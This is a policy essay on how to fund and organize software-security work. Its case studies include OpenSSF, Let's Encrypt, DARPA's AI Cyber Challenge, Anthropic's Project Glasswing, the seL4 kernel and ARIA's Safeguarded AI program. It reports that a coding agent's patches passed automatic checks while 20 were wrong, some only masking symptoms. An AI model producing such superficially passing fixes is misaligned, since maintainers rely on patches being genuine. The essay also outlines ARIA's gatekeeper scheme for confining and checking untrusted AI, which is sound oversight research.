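Rewriting libraries is the closest match. A funder can divide the work among teams, compare their costs, and ask one team to look for errors in another's translations. It could also copy the pilot stage, which sequenced 3% of the genome, by having three million of the Great Refactor's 100 million lines rewritten before paying for the rest. The limit on reserving regions would transfer well too, as long as the funder based it on how much of a team's rewritten code was in use. That would give the team a reason to help maintainers, whereas a team that could reserve three times as many lines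 as it had translated would rush through easy code.

Daily release needs one exception in security. Teams should publish their translations quickly so that others can test them and avoid repeating work. But a translator will sometimes find a serious flaw in the old library, which millions of machines may still be running. Publishing the flaw the same day would help attackers more than users, so the team should tell the maintainer privately and allow time for a fix.

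For a secure cluster, one coordinated project looks better than a race, because a partly secure facility has little value and few funders could afford two projects. The builders could publish most of the design but not the model weights.

Alignment research is a poor fit for a single central plan. The leaders of the Human Genome Project were excellent scientists with a clear goal, and they still underestimated the shotgun method. They could see their mistake within about two years because Celera produced a sequence that anyone could compare with theirs. If a central alignment project chose the wrong approach, its test results might keep improving while the underlying problem remained, and no finished product would reveal the error. It is safer to fund several approaches under different leaders and share infrastructure such as computing, test software and records of how models have failed.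 Some test questions would have to stay private because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers.

A focused research organization (FRO) could build much of that infrastructure at a far smaller scale than the genome project, whose US funding would have paid for more than 100 mid-sized FROs. The FRO's founders would need to choose a measurable product, such as a test suite that gives consistent results across laboratories, and leave the search for a solution to alignment to others.

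## Who fixes and maintains the code: the record of open-source security

Advocates of the five forms also disagree about whether building a tool, such as a test suite or a rewritten library, is harder than getting people to adopt and maintain it. A DARPA program puts most of its money into tools that don't exist yet, while an open-source foundation mostly pays people to maintain existing code. Open-source security is a good test of this question because foundations, a standing nonprofit, a DARPA contest and an AI company have all worked on it.

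Someone finds a security flaw, checks that it is real and tells the maintainers, who write a fix and release a new version. Distributors such as Ubuntu then include that version, and users install it. A fix protects users only once they install it, so the fairest way to compare these efforts is by how many of their fixes people are using.

### Heartbleed and the money that followed

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, became public in April 2014. A computer could test whether a connection was still open by sending a short message, stating its length and asking for it back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length matched the message. If an attacker sent one letter but gave its length as 64,000, the server returned the letter followed by whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords or the site's secret keys.

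The fix took a few lines of code, and OpenSSL's developers released it the same day. Server operators were much slower to install it. The security researcher Robert Graham found about 600,000 vulnerable servers just after the announcement, 318,000 a month later and 309,000 a month after that.

OpenSSL protected much of the web's traffic but received only about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Within weeks of Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. More than a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, promised it $3.9 million over three years. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and helped a few other neglected projects. In 2020 the Linux Foundation moved this work into a larger consortium, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

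The Log4j flaw of 2021 showed that a few well-chosen grants couldn't cover everything companies depended on. After a White House meeting in January 2022, the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF wrote *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan* (2022), which called for about $150 million over two years across ten streams of work, according to the Linux Foundation. One stream would pay outsiders to review up to 200 of the most critical components every year and make any necessary fixes. Companies pledged $30 million on the day the plan came out, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Software Security*.

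The rest of the money was slow to arrive. TechTarget (2023) reported that OpenSSF still hadn't reached $150 million. OpenSSF's general manager, Brian Behlendorf, said the figure had been meant to describe "true north". Nearly four years after the plan, Cybersecurity Dive found that the effort had made important progress and produced many tools for developers, but that generative AI had distracted the technology companies paying for it.

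It is hard to tell exactly how much of the plan happened, because companies did some of the work with their own staff. The clearest figures come from Alpha-Omega, a fund linked to OpenSSF that started in 2022 with money from Google and Microsoft. In 2023 it made ten grants worth a little over $2.8 million. By March 2026 it had made more than 70, worth over $20 million, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). That averages about $5 million a year, compared with the plan's $75 million.

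Alpha-Omega mostly uses this money to pay for maintainers' time. For example, it funded security work at Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. *Alpha Omega Grantee Outcomes By Investment 2023* (2024) explains that volunteer projects like Node.js lack the time, people and expertise to answer vulnerability reports as fast as users expect. A paid engineer inside the project can write a fix and ship it in the next ordinary release without having to persuade a stranger to accept it, but the work lasts only as long as the grant.

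### ISRG

The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) runs a service instead of giving grants. It opened Let's Encrypt to the public in December 2015 to give websites free certificates. A certificate lets a browser confirm which site it has reached and encrypt the connection. Website owners previously had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it.

Let's Encrypt automated all of this. A program on the website's server requests a certificate. Let's Encrypt sends back a random value for the program to post on the site, then checks that it is there. If it is, whoever made the request must control the site, and the program installs the certificate. The program repeats the process before the certificate expires. A hosting company can therefore switch on encryption for a million customers without any of them having to do anything.

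| | Mid-2017 | Early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Websites served | 46 million | 192 million |
| Full-time staff at ISRG | 11 | 13 |
| Annual budget | $2.61 million | $3.35 million |
| Budget per website | 5.7 cents | 1.7 cents |
| Share of web pages loaded over an encrypted connection | 58% | 81% |

By late 2025 Let's Encrypt was often issuing ten million certificates a day. Google helped in 2018, when its Chrome browser began labeling unencrypted sites "not secure", which put pressure on website owners that ISRG couldn't have applied by itself. But the design of the service also mattered a great deal. Its founders treated installation and renewal as part of the product, so adoption didn't need a separate campaign.

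ISRG has since tried to do something similar for memory safety, which is harder because it means replacing software that already works. It chose to replace sudo, the command that lets an ordinary Linux user act as an administrator. In 2021 researchers found a memory error that had been in sudo for almost ten years and could let any user take full control of the machine.

With money from Amazon Web Services, ISRG hired two software companies, Tweede golf and Ferrous Systems, to write sudo-rs, a Rust version of sudo. The companies released the first stable version in August 2023. They left out some rarely used features and took advice from Todd Miller, who had maintained the original for about 30 years. ISRG then passed the project to the Trifecta Tech Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit that maintains such software. Canonical paid for features that Ubuntu needed and made sudo-rs the default in Ubuntu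 25.10, released in October 2025.

At each step a named organization agreed to do the next job and usually had money for it. Canonical's decision also made the program the default for everyone who installed that version of Ubuntu. Still, the program took more than two years to go from stable to the default in one distribution. The work continued after the switch, because within weeks the maintainers had to fix two new security flaws. One of them could show part of a password on the screen if the user started typing it and then waited too long.

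### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA paid for tools that could do some of the maintainers' work automatically. Its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, was a contest to build AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. Seven of the 42 semifinal teams won $2 million each and a place in the final, where the top three won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

The final lasted about 143 hours, and nobody could intervene while the systems ran. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The organizers took real open-source programs in C and Java and planted flaws in them, many inspired by past vulnerabilities. Depending on the task, a system had to search a whole program or only a recent change.

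A system earned up to two points for an input that made a program fail and up to six for a patch that repaired it without breaking anything else. It could also earn points for judging whether a warning from another tool was correct, and for matching its patches to the right flaws. Late answers earned less, and too many wrong answers reduced a team's score. The organizers tested each patch against every team's attacks, so a patch that blocked only one way to trigger a flaw might fail.

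Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11 of them. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

Early reports gave lower success rates because DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* said that the teams had found 77% of the flaws (54 of 70) and patched 61% (43 of 70). The administrator later reviewed the contest and reduced the total to 63, so the same counts gave rates of 86% and 68%.

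The teams spent an average of about $152 on each competition task they attempted, so a successful repair cost more. That figure leaves out two years of development and any time maintainers later spend reviewing the patches.

### What separated the teams

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the finalists' code and the organizers' records. Several of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which helped build the winning system. Their main finding is that Team Atlanta won largely because its system kept running, while those from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working partway through the contest. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, Trail of Bits 219.4 and Theori 210.7. Theori would have come second if it hadn't lost 16.3 points for inaccurate answers.

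About half the planted flaws were fairly easy to find. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer under good conditions, it found 34 of the 63. They estimate that a system that reliably applied such basic techniques would have finished in the top three. The language models did help, since the finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, often by working out what kind of input a program expected.

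The study's results on patches matter more for maintainers. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, the planted flaws along with inputs that triggered them. Its patches for 53 of the flaws passed every automatic check, but human reviewers found 20 of those patches wrong. Some hid the symptom, for example by putting an arbitrary limit on an endless loop. Another stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. The agent used a model from February 2025, and current models would probably do better. But as long as some plausible patches are wrong, a maintainer has to understand each one before accepting it.

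DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software after the contest, with up to $10,000 per project. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the time this ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Linux, Android and the database SQLite. DARPA paid out $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. It tracked how the teams worked with maintainers, but the published results don't include how many fixes the maintainers accepted.

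Critical infrastructure operators were harder to reach. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander said some didn't understand how the tools would fit their systems, while others wanted help but couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits had more success with medical devices, where it worked with the health department, hospitals and their suppliers.

All seven finalists agreed to release their systems as open source. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the systems ran on large cloud clusters and cost hundreds of dollars per program, whereas a volunteer needs something that runs cheaply on one machine. A program manager who wanted maintainers to use the winning system could have added a prize for the best system that runs on a laptop.

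### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic used an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search for flaws on a much larger scale. Its Project Glasswing gave the model to organizations that build or maintain important software, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for its models and $4 million in cash (Zemlin, 2026, *Introducing Project Glasswing*). Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF shared $2.5 million of the cash, and the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, received $1.5 million.

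Partners with paid engineers got quick results. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also reports that business customers using Claude Security, a related product with a less powerful model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code during the product's first three weeks. Anthropic says open-source patching is slower largely because it usually depends on volunteers.

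For open-source code, Anthropic ran the searches itself and hired six security firms to check the results. The table compares May figures from Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, with November figures from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains. The May number of possible flaws comes instead from Anthropic's update that month.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
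| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Fixes as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers had been slow to fix even the flaws reported early. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those reports after more than five months. Some reports were duplicates or mistakes, so the share of real flaws fixed could be higher.

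The security firms are a bottleneck too. By November they had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 reviewed reports to maintainers. It had sent another 3,225 without independent checks. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it still doesn't have enough people to validate what its models find.

Outsiders disagree about how much the project has achieved. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), published in June, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the missing details "a big problem". VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 of them new since September, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The ledger omits most details until a flaw's disclosure period ends,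 which may explain why its count is lower than the dashboard's. VulnCheck had also traced 442 entries in the main public catalog of software flaws to Anthropic, so 217 is probably too low.

VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of those 442 flaws. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, since the project's purpose is to fix them before attackers find them.

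### Maintainer capacity as a limit

By May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. In October the company tried a different approach with its OSS Scanner service, where maintainers who join get reports directly from the model without waiting for a human check. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

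The early experience of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, wasn't encouraging. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said in November that he had received 45 reports, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 that curl had published, the project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. If each rejected report took three hours to check, the 19 would have taken one person about a week and a half. People have examined curl's code unusually closely, so reports on a less tested library might be more useful, but that library would also have fewer people to read them.

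The OpenJS Foundation, which supports Node.js and other JavaScript projects, paused its security work from September 17 to October 6, after a similar break at curl. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, writes that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work in JavaScript projects. No emergency came up during the pause. OpenJS published 34 vulnerability records in September, its highest monthly number so far, all of them before the pause began.

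AI companies have responded with more funding, but much of it is in model credits, which maintainers can't live on. In March 2026, seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, partly to help maintainers cope with AI-generated reports. In August, according to SecurityWeek, Anthropic added $35 million in credits for its models for groups that help maintainers. The same amount in cash could have paid 175 engineers $200,000 each for a year. Credits can help a maintainer write a patch, but they don't give a volunteer with a full-time job more time to review it.

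Another approach is to send fewer reports and check them better. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. The work of sorting then falls to two large companies that have the resources to do it.

### Fixes in use

No two of these efforts count the same thing, so the comparison is rough.

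| Effort | Form | Work completed | Evidence that people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Infrastructure Initiative, OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega | Consortium | More than 70 grants by Alpha-Omega alone | Paid maintainers release fixes directly, but there is no overall count |
| ISRG | Standing nonprofit | Let's Encrypt; sudo-rs | 192 million websites by 2020; the default in Ubuntu 25.10 |
| AI Cyber Challenge | DARPA-style program | 43 planted flaws patched; 83 real flaws found in the follow-up | No published count of accepted fixes |
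| Project Glasswing | Company | 5,087 possible flaws reported to open-source projects | 629 fixes released; nobody knows how many users have installed them |

ISRG has the best evidence that its work is used, though it also chose work where use is easy to see. Websites have to install a certificate for it to have any effect, but the benefit of an Alpha-Omega grant is harder to see because it may be a flaw that never reaches a release. Glasswing can show the most fixes for individual flaws, achieved in seven months. The AI Cyber Challenge might look better if DARPA published what happened to its 83 flaws.

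The argument about building and adoption is largely over for tools that find flaws. The tools work, but too few people can check reports, write good fixes and release them. DARPA and the AI companies deserve much of the credit for the tools, but another contest to find flaws would add to a backlog that maintainers already can't clear. A funder would probably get more fixes into use by paying maintainers, or engineers whom the maintainers trust to do this work for them.

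Rewriting code in Rust could shorten the queue of bug reports. About two thirds of the Glasswing flaws that Anthropic lists with public catalog numbers are memory errors, including a new one in Dnsmasq, and Rust would have prevented most of them. The share of memory errors would be lower across all software, because Anthropic scanned a lot of C code. A project like the Great Refactor would ask maintainers to accept one very large change instead of years of small reports. That may be harder for a volunteer who has written C for 20 years and doesn't know Rust, unless an organization like Trifecta offers to maintain the new version.

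## What happens when the host withdraws: the history of seL4

As long as anyone uses a piece of software, it needs people who understand it, and supporters of the five forms disagree about who should employ those people. Convergent expects each focused research organization (FRO) to hand over its work after a few years, while supporters of national laboratories prefer a permanent employer. The team behind seL4, the verified kernel in the HACMS helicopter, has worked at a government research center, a national science agency and a university. The science agency dropped the team, although it had seemed the most secure of the three.

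### What the team proved, and at what cost

One mistake in a kernel can undo all of a system's other protections. The team wrote three descriptions of seL4. The first is an abstract specification of what each operation must achieve. The second is more detailed and came from a working prototype in Haskell, which is easier to reason about than C. The third is the C code that runs on real machines. The team proved that the detailed version does only what the abstract specification allows, and that the C code does only what the detailed version allows.

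The team finished the proof on July 29, 2009. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and that verification exposed another 144. By 2013 the team had also proved that seL4 enforces access permissions, that it can stop information leaking between separated programs, and that the compiled machine code matches the C. The proofs still assume that the hardware, the startup code and some hand-written assembly code work correctly.

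| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proof tools and libraries that other projects can reuse | 9 |
| seL4's own specifications and correctness proof | 11.5 |
| **Total** | **22.7** |

Klein and colleagues put the total cost at $362 per line of code. They estimated that a similar team could reuse the tools and methods to repeat the work on a new kernel for $127 a line. According to Trustworthy Systems, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, of which the team verified 7,500, and the proof ran to 200,000 lines. Gernot Heiser, the group's founder, says in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), on the blog microkerneldude, that people wrote only 165,000 of those lines by hand.

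The proof also needs maintenance whenever the kernel changes. One small new feature took a day to design and write, and up to a week to verify. When the team added interrupts and a new way of managing memory, the programming took several months of work and updating the proof took one and a half to two person-years. A company that adopts seL4 therefore depends on someone being able to repair the proofs.

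### Why a Rust rewrite costs so much less

IFP's budget for the Great Refactor comes to about $1 a line, which is very cheap even for a rewrite without proofs. Wallach (2026) cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. IFP is relying on AI to do most of the work.

A Rust rewrite and a correctness proof also provide different kinds of assurance. The Rust compiler prevents most memory errors, and tests can show that the new library behaves like the old one on the inputs tested, but a mistake that appears only on other inputs could survive. seL4's proof covers every input, but it establishes only what the specification requires. Heiser gives the example of a program that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification requires only a list of the right length in ascending order, a program could ignore its input, return 0, 1, 2 and so on, and still satisfy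 it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, which makes the proof longer.

Heiser cites research on seL4 and similar proofs which found that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. A specification ten times as long would need a proof about 100 times as long. If engineers could split the program into ten independent parts, the ten proofs together would be only ten times as long as the original, though the engineers would also have to prove that the parts work together. seL4 is hard to split because almost every part affects the others. File systems are easier to split. In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), Heiser reported that verifying two functions of a file system took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4.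 Much of that saving came from a new programming language that generated part of the proof automatically.

At $127 a line, verifying 100 million lines would cost $12.7 billion. The three verification experts in IFP's budget could verify about 22,000 lines in five years at the pace Klein and colleagues expected for a second kernel. With AI, they could probably work much faster. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4, although people had already worked out which theorems to prove.

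### NICTA and the open license

NICTA, a research center funded by the Australian government, built seL4. The kernel and its correctness proof took roughly five people working full-time from 2005 to 2009, so an FRO could have done the work. But an FRO with a five-year life would have closed just after finishing the proof and before anyone used the kernel in a product. Boeing's helicopter first flew with seL4 in 2015, and defense products containing it shipped around 2018.

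Commercial ownership nearly kept seL4 out of general use. Sadler's *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped* reports that the group spun out Open Kernel Labs in 2006 and that the American defense contractor General Dynamics bought the company in 2012. The company's Australian office later closed. An early release of the kernel, which Klein announced on a mailing list, provided the specification and ready-to-run copies for noncommercial use only.

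On July 29, 2014, the fifth anniversary of the proof, the kernel and its proofs became open source under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL) (Heiser, 2014, *seL4 is free!*). Anyone can use and change GPL software, including for profit, but those who distribute a changed version must share its source code on the same terms. General Dynamics kept ownership and could still sell other licenses to companies that didn't want to share their changes, according to Computerworld's *NICTA pushes seL4 microkernel beyond drones*.

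### CSIRO takes over, then leaves

In mid-2015 CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, absorbed NICTA into a unit called Data61. The group shrank even though it says it brought in millions of dollars a year from outside funders, including DARPA and the German company HENSOLDT Cyber (Trustworthy Systems' *News* (2021)). The table's January figures come from a talk, Heiser (2022), in *The seL4 Foundation*. They cover only the core seL4 team, so the fall during 2019 may look steeper than it was.

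| Date | Employer | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | NICTA | About five full-time on the kernel and its proof |
| Mid-2019 | Mostly CSIRO | More than 50 |
| January 2020 | CSIRO 34, University of New South Wales (UNSW) 4 | 38 |
| January 2021 | CSIRO 21, UNSW 5 | 26 |
| July 2021 | UNSW | Fewer than 20 |
| January 2022 | UNSW | 22 |

In April 2020 the group and its supporters launched the seL4 Foundation as a project of the Linux Foundation. The first reason Heiser gave for creating it, in *The seL4 Foundation* (2020), was to keep seL4 going without depending on any one organization. The group took three seats on the board and promised to stay involved for at least five years. CSIRO (2020) quoted the acting director of Data61 expressing pride in leading the foundation's creation.

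Thirteen months later, CSIRO decided to disband the group. It told staff they would move to AI projects or lose their jobs, according to iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*. A spokesperson called the field mature and "now well supported outside the organisation". CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, told a Senate hearing that AI was now the priority. He also doubted that anyone could build an Australian company around seL4, because it was mature and open source.

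Heiser led the group, so he had an interest in saving it. In *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done*, he compared CSIRO's argument to declaring engine research finished more than a century ago because an engine had powered a car. The kernel was good enough to use, but the team hadn't finished verifying a version with guarantees for real-time systems, where a late response can be dangerous. The team also couldn't yet stop one program from learning another's secrets by measuring how long operations took, or verify a version that ran on several processor cores.

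Later events support what Heiser said about the research. Proofcraft, a company founded by the group's former verification leaders, finished verifying the real-time version only in June 2026, and for one type of processor (Proofcraft, 2026). The UNSW group is still working on timing leaks, and engineers are still proposing designs for a verified multicore kernel. CSIRO's claim about outside support was also too optimistic. In April 2021 the foundation had about $115,000 to spend that financial year (seL4 Foundation, 2021), which was not enough to pay one of the Great Refactor's Rust engineers for a year.

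Marshall's point about national benefit is harder to dismiss. The open license let American drone makers and German chip companies use the kernel without paying Australia. A national agency that must show its taxpayers a return may drop a public good for that reason, even when the work is excellent.

### The rescue by UNSW

Less than two weeks after CSIRO confirmed its decision, UNSW, where Heiser was a professor, agreed to support the group until the end of 2021 and took over outstanding contracts. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto and Singapore's science agency had reportedly shown interest in acquiring the team, according to iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*.

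Of the 22 people on the team in January 2022, 13 had stayed through the upheaval and nine were new. Heiser counted ten former members who still worked with the seL4 community and ten who no longer did. He called CSIRO's withdrawal a "near-death experience" and thought that without UNSW the team would have broken up completely, which might have been fatal for seL4. Heiser worked for UNSW, but his claim is plausible, because even with the university's help the community lost ten people who knew the project well.

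### The foundation since 2022

The foundation coordinates the seL4 community but has never had enough money to employ the team. In Heiser's comparison of 2022 budgets, the foundation had 4% of the total, the UNSW group had 15%, and an industry consortium that was still forming had 81%.

In 2025 the foundation began leaving the Linux Foundation to become an independent Swiss association. Members had needed to join both organizations, which cost a company with 20 employees $8,000 a year. The proposed new fee was 2,500 Swiss francs, about $3,070, according to Andronick's *seL4 Foundation Update*. Apple joined the foundation in 2024, and MEP, which makes communication systems for air traffic control, in 2025. Several other recent members, including Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, joined as associates, who paid no fee under the original rules, so they add expertise and credibility but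 not necessarily income.

The foundation's founders had hoped that companies would share the cost of verifying seL4 for 64-bit Arm processors, which was more than most could pay alone. Proofcraft completed the main security proofs for those processors in August 2026 and credits the support of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A single government agency therefore seems to have paid for much of the work that the founders had hoped members would fund together.

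The project also still depends on a few people. June Andronick, who once led the group at CSIRO, now runs both Proofcraft and the foundation. This helps the two work together, but Proofcraft sells verification services and the foundation is supposed to be neutral. Andronick has persuaded the people drafting a European security standard for operating systems to include formal verification, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). If formal verification stays in the final version, companies selling in Europe could use proofs to help show that they comply with the law, which would give them a reason to pay for proofs.

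### Which safeguards mattered

The open license mattered most, because the other safeguards depended on it. UNSW could continue developing the kernel, and Proofcraft could sell services for it, without buying rights from CSIRO or General Dynamics. Under the earlier noncommercial terms, both would have needed permission for much of this work. OpenAI's Superalignment researchers could take far less with them when the company dissolved their team. But the open license provided no money for salaries, and Heiser had warned in 2020 that very few people understood how a change to the kernel would affect its proofs.

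Outside contracts helped pay salaries when the funding could move with the staff. An Australian Research Council grant funded a security proof that the group finished in July 2021, two months after CSIRO's decision. But CSIRO returned US Air Force money for research on timing leaks, which put that work at risk. A funder can reduce this risk by writing into the grant that the money moves with the team if the host closes the group.

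The foundation helped in a different way, by controlling the seL4 trademark, website address and public code repository, so users still knew where to find the official version after CSIRO left. The timing was lucky, because the group had only moved its day-to-day work off an internal server in April 2021, a month before the announcement.

UNSW's emergency money was just as important, and nobody had arranged it in advance. A safety engineering project could set aside a reserve for such an emergency. At $350,000 per person-year, keeping 20 people together for six months would cost $3.5 million, or 10% of the budget of a middle-sized FRO.

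## Whether the plan can change as AI advances

A focused research organization (FRO) plans for three to seven years, but AI companies release stronger models every few months. A team could spend two years building a system to do what a general-purpose model can already do by the time the team finishes. ARIA, the British research agency, faced this problem in 2025, when it was about to give £18 million (about $24 million) to a new organization for work that AI companies seemed likely to do anyway.

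### ARIA's original plan

ARIA published the thesis for its Safeguarded AI program in early 2024 and backed it with £59 million. The program aimed to let people benefit from very capable AI without having to trust it. Suppose a grid operator wants AI to decide which power stations to run. Engineers, with help from AI, would write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety requirement, such as a maximum acceptable chance of a blackout. A powerful AI in a sealed environment would then design a controller and prove that it met the requirement. A separate program would check the proof, and a more cautious backup controller would take over if a safety check failed. ARIA called this arrangement a gatekeeper. The proof doesn't cover dangers that the model leaves out.

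ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from April of that year, describes three technical areas:

- **Scaffolding** would produce the languages and software for writing models and requirements and for checking proofs.
- **Machine learning** would adapt AI systems to help write the models and to produce controllers and proofs.
- **Applications** would try the method in fields such as energy, transport and healthcare.

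ARIA in effect planned to put an FRO inside a DARPA-style program. It wanted a single nonprofit to do all the machine-learning work for £18 million, almost a third of the program's money. The nonprofit would fine-tune existing frontier models. Because the results might be dangerous if misused, ARIA required excellent security and a board whose sole mission was to ensure that releases served humanity. Companies and universities couldn't host the work directly, but they could set up a separate nonprofit to do it.

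The competition had two stages. In April, ARIA offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to support three and a half months of writing full proposals. In June, ARIA opened the main competition to everyone, with a deadline of October 1. Applicants had to write 30 to 50 pages and show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if the applicant won. The winner would work from the beginning of 2026 until the program ended in late 2027.

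### How ARIA stopped the award

In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the program's director, David Dalrymple, recalled underestimating how capable every frontier model of the previous year would be. This made a team dedicated to this kind of machine learning seem much less valuable, because AI companies would probably soon supply many of the same capabilities.

Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told his colleague Nora Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that the program would probably reject every applicant. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't considered that but quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved the decision on a call. ARIA moved the £18 million to the scaffolding work.

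A few months later, ARIA canceled a second competition, which would have funded another round of applications in physical systems such as energy networks, and decided to concentrate on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the plan had assumed companies might not make the riskiest models openly available, and that AI progress had disproved this. Existing application projects could run to their scheduled end. Ammann then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

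### Whether the cancellation was good management

Dalrymple's forecast has held up well for software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex did better than systems with a hand-designed procedure for writing proofs. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which off-the-shelf models produced verified programs for only 27% of tasks in the proof language Lean. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its agents had written more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions (Kohli and Chaudhuri, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, 2026). A British nonprofit that began hiring in January 2026 would have struggled to keep up with this progress. The forecast is less certain for power grids and other physical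 systems, where the hard part may be building an accurate model.

The less flattering interpretation is that ARIA designed a plan that AI progress was likely to overtake, and applicants bore the consequences. ARIA knew about the risk, because its June call asked applicants to predict how general improvements in AI would affect their results. If five teams shared the £1 million, each received about £200,000 to prepare a proposal. A team that did the same work without a grant would have borne that cost itself. Applicants also had to find donors, and ARIA encouraged them to get written commitments from people they hoped to hire. ARIA had warned in April that it might fund nobody if no team inspired enough confidence, but it didn't say that it might end the competition without reading the proposals.

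Stopping was still the right choice, since the £18 million at stake was much larger than the applicants' likely costs. ARIA could have reduced those costs by saying in the June call what an off-the-shelf model would have to achieve for ARIA to cancel the award. It could also have paid something to the unfunded teams that were close to finishing.

However, better models from AI companies didn't replace everything the nonprofit was supposed to provide. ARIA had wanted an independent organization with unusually strong governance to control these capabilities, and had planned for it to take over maintenance of the program's software in 2027. Ammann's revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI* lists maintenance of the software after the program ends as an open question.

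### The program since May 2026

Ammann's thesis, published in May 2026, gives two reasons for the new direction. AI has advanced faster than ARIA expected, and countries have become less likely to agree soon that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. The program now tries to make society more resilient by verifying the software and other systems that AI agents produce.

ARIA's toolkit has become more ambitious. Existing proof software stores work in text files that people edit. ARIA wants a shared database that many agents can use at once and that can reject changes submitted without a valid proof. Other teams are designing ways for people to inspect the specifications and assumptions, because a computer can't check those for them.

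ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, offers £20 million for cybersecurity. ARIA plans to give three to six teams about £2.5–3.5 million each to build and verify important security software. One suggested target is SSH, the program administrators use to control servers remotely. A flaw in it could give attackers control of millions of machines. A separate red team will attack everything the builders produce, much as DARPA's hackers did in HACMS. Kathleen Fisher, the first manager of HACMS, now runs ARIA.

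This time ARIA has scheduled regular opportunities to change direction. Teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify something, one week for the red team to attack it, and one week to review the results and choose the next target. Applicants write five pages instead of up to 50. They can keep ownership of their software but must publish the specifications and proofs.

It is too early to judge the results. ARIA planned for the first teams to start on September 1, but still hadn't named them in early December. It was accepting further applications and reviewing them every quarter, and had reserved the right to pause or close the call early.

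### What small teams have built with AI agents

ARIA expects each cybersecurity team to have two to four people, far fewer than a typical FRO. Several projects in 2026 suggest that this is realistic. The table's figures for the first two projects come from Anthropic (2026), and those for the Ladybird web browser come from its developer's account on Willison's blog (2026).

| Project | Output | People and time |
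|---|---|---|
| Bun, from Zig to Rust | About a million lines of Rust | One lead developer, under two weeks |
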